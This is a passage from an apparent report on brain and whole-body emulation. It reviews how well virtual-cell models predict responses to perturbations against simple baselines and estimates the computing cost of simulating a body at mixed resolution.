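Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reached a similar result at Pfizer in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. In *Systema*, simple averages matched established models across ten datasets, and *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) extends the pattern to four more. The large models do better on some benchmarks that measure success differently, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as open.

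The choice of measure matters because a model can get the overall pattern right and the details wrong. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six prediction models and three simple baselines on unfamiliar cells, genes and drugs. In one test with new donors, the predicted and measured changes correlated above 0.9 for all nine, but they correctly identified only about 35% of the 50 most affected genes. For new drugs, two of the models predicted the direction of change correctly about 81% of the time, but predicted changes less than a third of the real size. A tissue simulation would need the size as well as the direction, because a cell that releases a third of the right amount of hormone affects its neighbours differently.

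Competitions have produced similar results. More than 1,200 teams submitted results to the first Virtual Cell Challenge, and Arc Institute acknowledges in its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that prediction models were not yet consistently ahead. In *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, pablormier describes how a team came 14th with a small model that trained in minutes. The second challenge, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), was harder. It asked for the effects of switching off genes in six cell lines, supplied no training set, and used lines whose responses to disturbance no model had been trained on. Illumina's team won, and according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers.

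The best general model now predicts cells' responses to interventions clearly better than the average response does. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on 564 million single-cell profiles and then on 15,905 drugs, gene changes and other interventions. The model was trained to predict how each response differs from the average, so it could not score well by repeating the average. Across 32 tests it recovered 49% of the signal that any model could recover, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. The team also used it to choose drugs that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise. Some of those drugs worked in the laboratory, though the effects varied between cell lines.

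### What a virtual cell costs to run

CellGemma's training data contain 500 billion tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, or about 890 per cell. A language model needs roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. For a model with a billion parameters,

> 890 tokens × 2 × 10^9 FLOP = 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP per predicted cell

If a simulation made one new prediction per cell every simulated hour, it would average 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s per cell and 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the body's nucleated cells. This total is 1/2,000 of the lowest estimate for counting molecules, and about 3.5% of what the world's AI chips can do at 8-bit precision. The simple formulas need even less computing power. A linear model that stores ten numbers for each of 20,000 genes takes about 4 × 10^5 FLOP per prediction, or 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole body.

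However, no current virtual cell could fill this role. The models predict the RNA in a cell, usually one grown in a laboratory dish, at one moment after an intervention. A tissue simulation also needs predictions of what the cell releases, how hard it pulls on its neighbours and when it divides. It would have to feed each prediction into the next, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small over hundreds of simulated hours.

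In *Generating synthetic multidimensional molecular time series data for machine learning*, An and Cockrell (2023) doubt that experiments can ever supply enough training data, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of measurements. Human cells have about 2 × 10^8 possible pairs of genes, for example, compared with the 15,905 interventions behind CellGemma. They would instead write rules for the cell's main functions and represent everything unknown with adjustable variables for how strongly the cell responds. They acknowledge that the benefits are still hypothetical. CellGemma's results somewhat weaken their argument about training data, since the model predicted useful drug effects that were absent from the data it was trained on.

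### What a body adds to a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom include a body in their roadmap because a brain cut off from sensation and movement stops working normally. They distinguish an adequate body, which gives the brain enough of the right information to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels like the original.

An adequate body takes very little computing power to simulate. A body with 1,000 bones, muscles and other parts, each updated 1,000 times a second at 1,000 FLOP per update, would need 10^9 FLOP/s. A few million sensory nerve fibres would add about 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and drawing a realistic scene for the eyes perhaps 10^13. The total is at most 0.03% of the 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s needed for the brain's electrical signals. Physics programs written for robotics already simulate muscles and joints at this level of detail.

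The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes the case for simulating the body coarsely. Supporters argue that a person's identity lies in the memories and traits that the brain stores, since people lose limbs, receive new organs and hear through implants without becoming someone else. An emulated brain that can still learn might adapt to a new body as people adapt to these changes.

One argument for a more detailed body is that people tune their movements to their own limb lengths and muscle strength, so a generic body might make a pianist clumsy. Copying those measurements would take almost no extra computing. Another argument is that hormones and other chemicals in the blood affect mood and motivation. A program could track 100 hormones in 1,000 regions of the body with about 10^6 FLOP/s if it had formulas for how the glands respond. The difficulty is finding those formulas for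 a particular person, which again depends more on measurement than on computing power.

Individual cells matter when a few of them determine what happens to the rest. A new infection may at first activate only about one in 100,000 T cells (a type of immune cell), because each carries a receptor for a different target. These cells then set off signals that reach the brain and cause fever and fatigue. A model that stores only the average T cell would miss the start of this response. Cancer can begin with a mutation in a single cell, which a model of average cells would also miss.

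Simulating development is harder still. One fertilised egg becomes 36 trillion cells after about 45 doublings. If all the cells kept dividing equally, an error in one cell after ten doublings would affect about a thousandth of the later body. Someone emulating an existing adult can skip development by starting from measurements of the adult body, but someone studying birth defects has to simulate it.

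### A body at mixed resolution

A practical simulation would probably combine several levels of detail. Suppose the brain has five-compartment neurons and also tracks 1,000 kinds of molecule at each synapse. One in every thousand nucleated cells outside the brain has a modelled interior, at the lowest cost extrapolated from Karr's group. These 7 billion cells might include the hormone-producing glands and a sample of the immune system. Every other cell is a simple unit with one update per minute:

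| Part | FLOP/s | Bytes of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 2 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 |
| 7 billion cells with interiors | 7 × 10^21 | 10^15 |
| The other cells as simple units | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Fluids, chemicals and hormones | 3 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Total | 7 × 10^21 | 7 × 10^17 |

The total computing speed required is about 3,200 times LineShine's headline speed. The brain accounts for nearly all the memory, because of its synapses, but only 0.03% of the arithmetic. Simulating 2 million cells with their interiors, or roughly 12 milligrams of tissue, takes as much arithmetic as simulating the brain.

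Changing the model for those 7 billion cells changes the answer completely:

| Model for the 7 billion cells | Total FLOP/s | Brain's share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple units | 2 × 10^18 | 98% |
| Learned surrogate, one prediction per hour | 6 × 10^18 | 37% |
| Number of each kind of molecule, low estimate | 7 × 10^21 | 0.03% |
| Number of each kind of molecule, high estimate | 7 × 10^25 | 0.000003% |

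Sampling could make the detailed versions feasible. If cells of the same type behave alike, a program can model 1,000 representatives of each of the body's 400 or so cell types and apply the results to the rest. At the low estimate, this takes 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a fifth of the computing power needed for the brain. Sampling would suit liver or fat cells under ordinary conditions, but not T cells or tumours, where rare, atypical cells matter most. The program would have to detect those cells during the simulation and model each one's interior separately.
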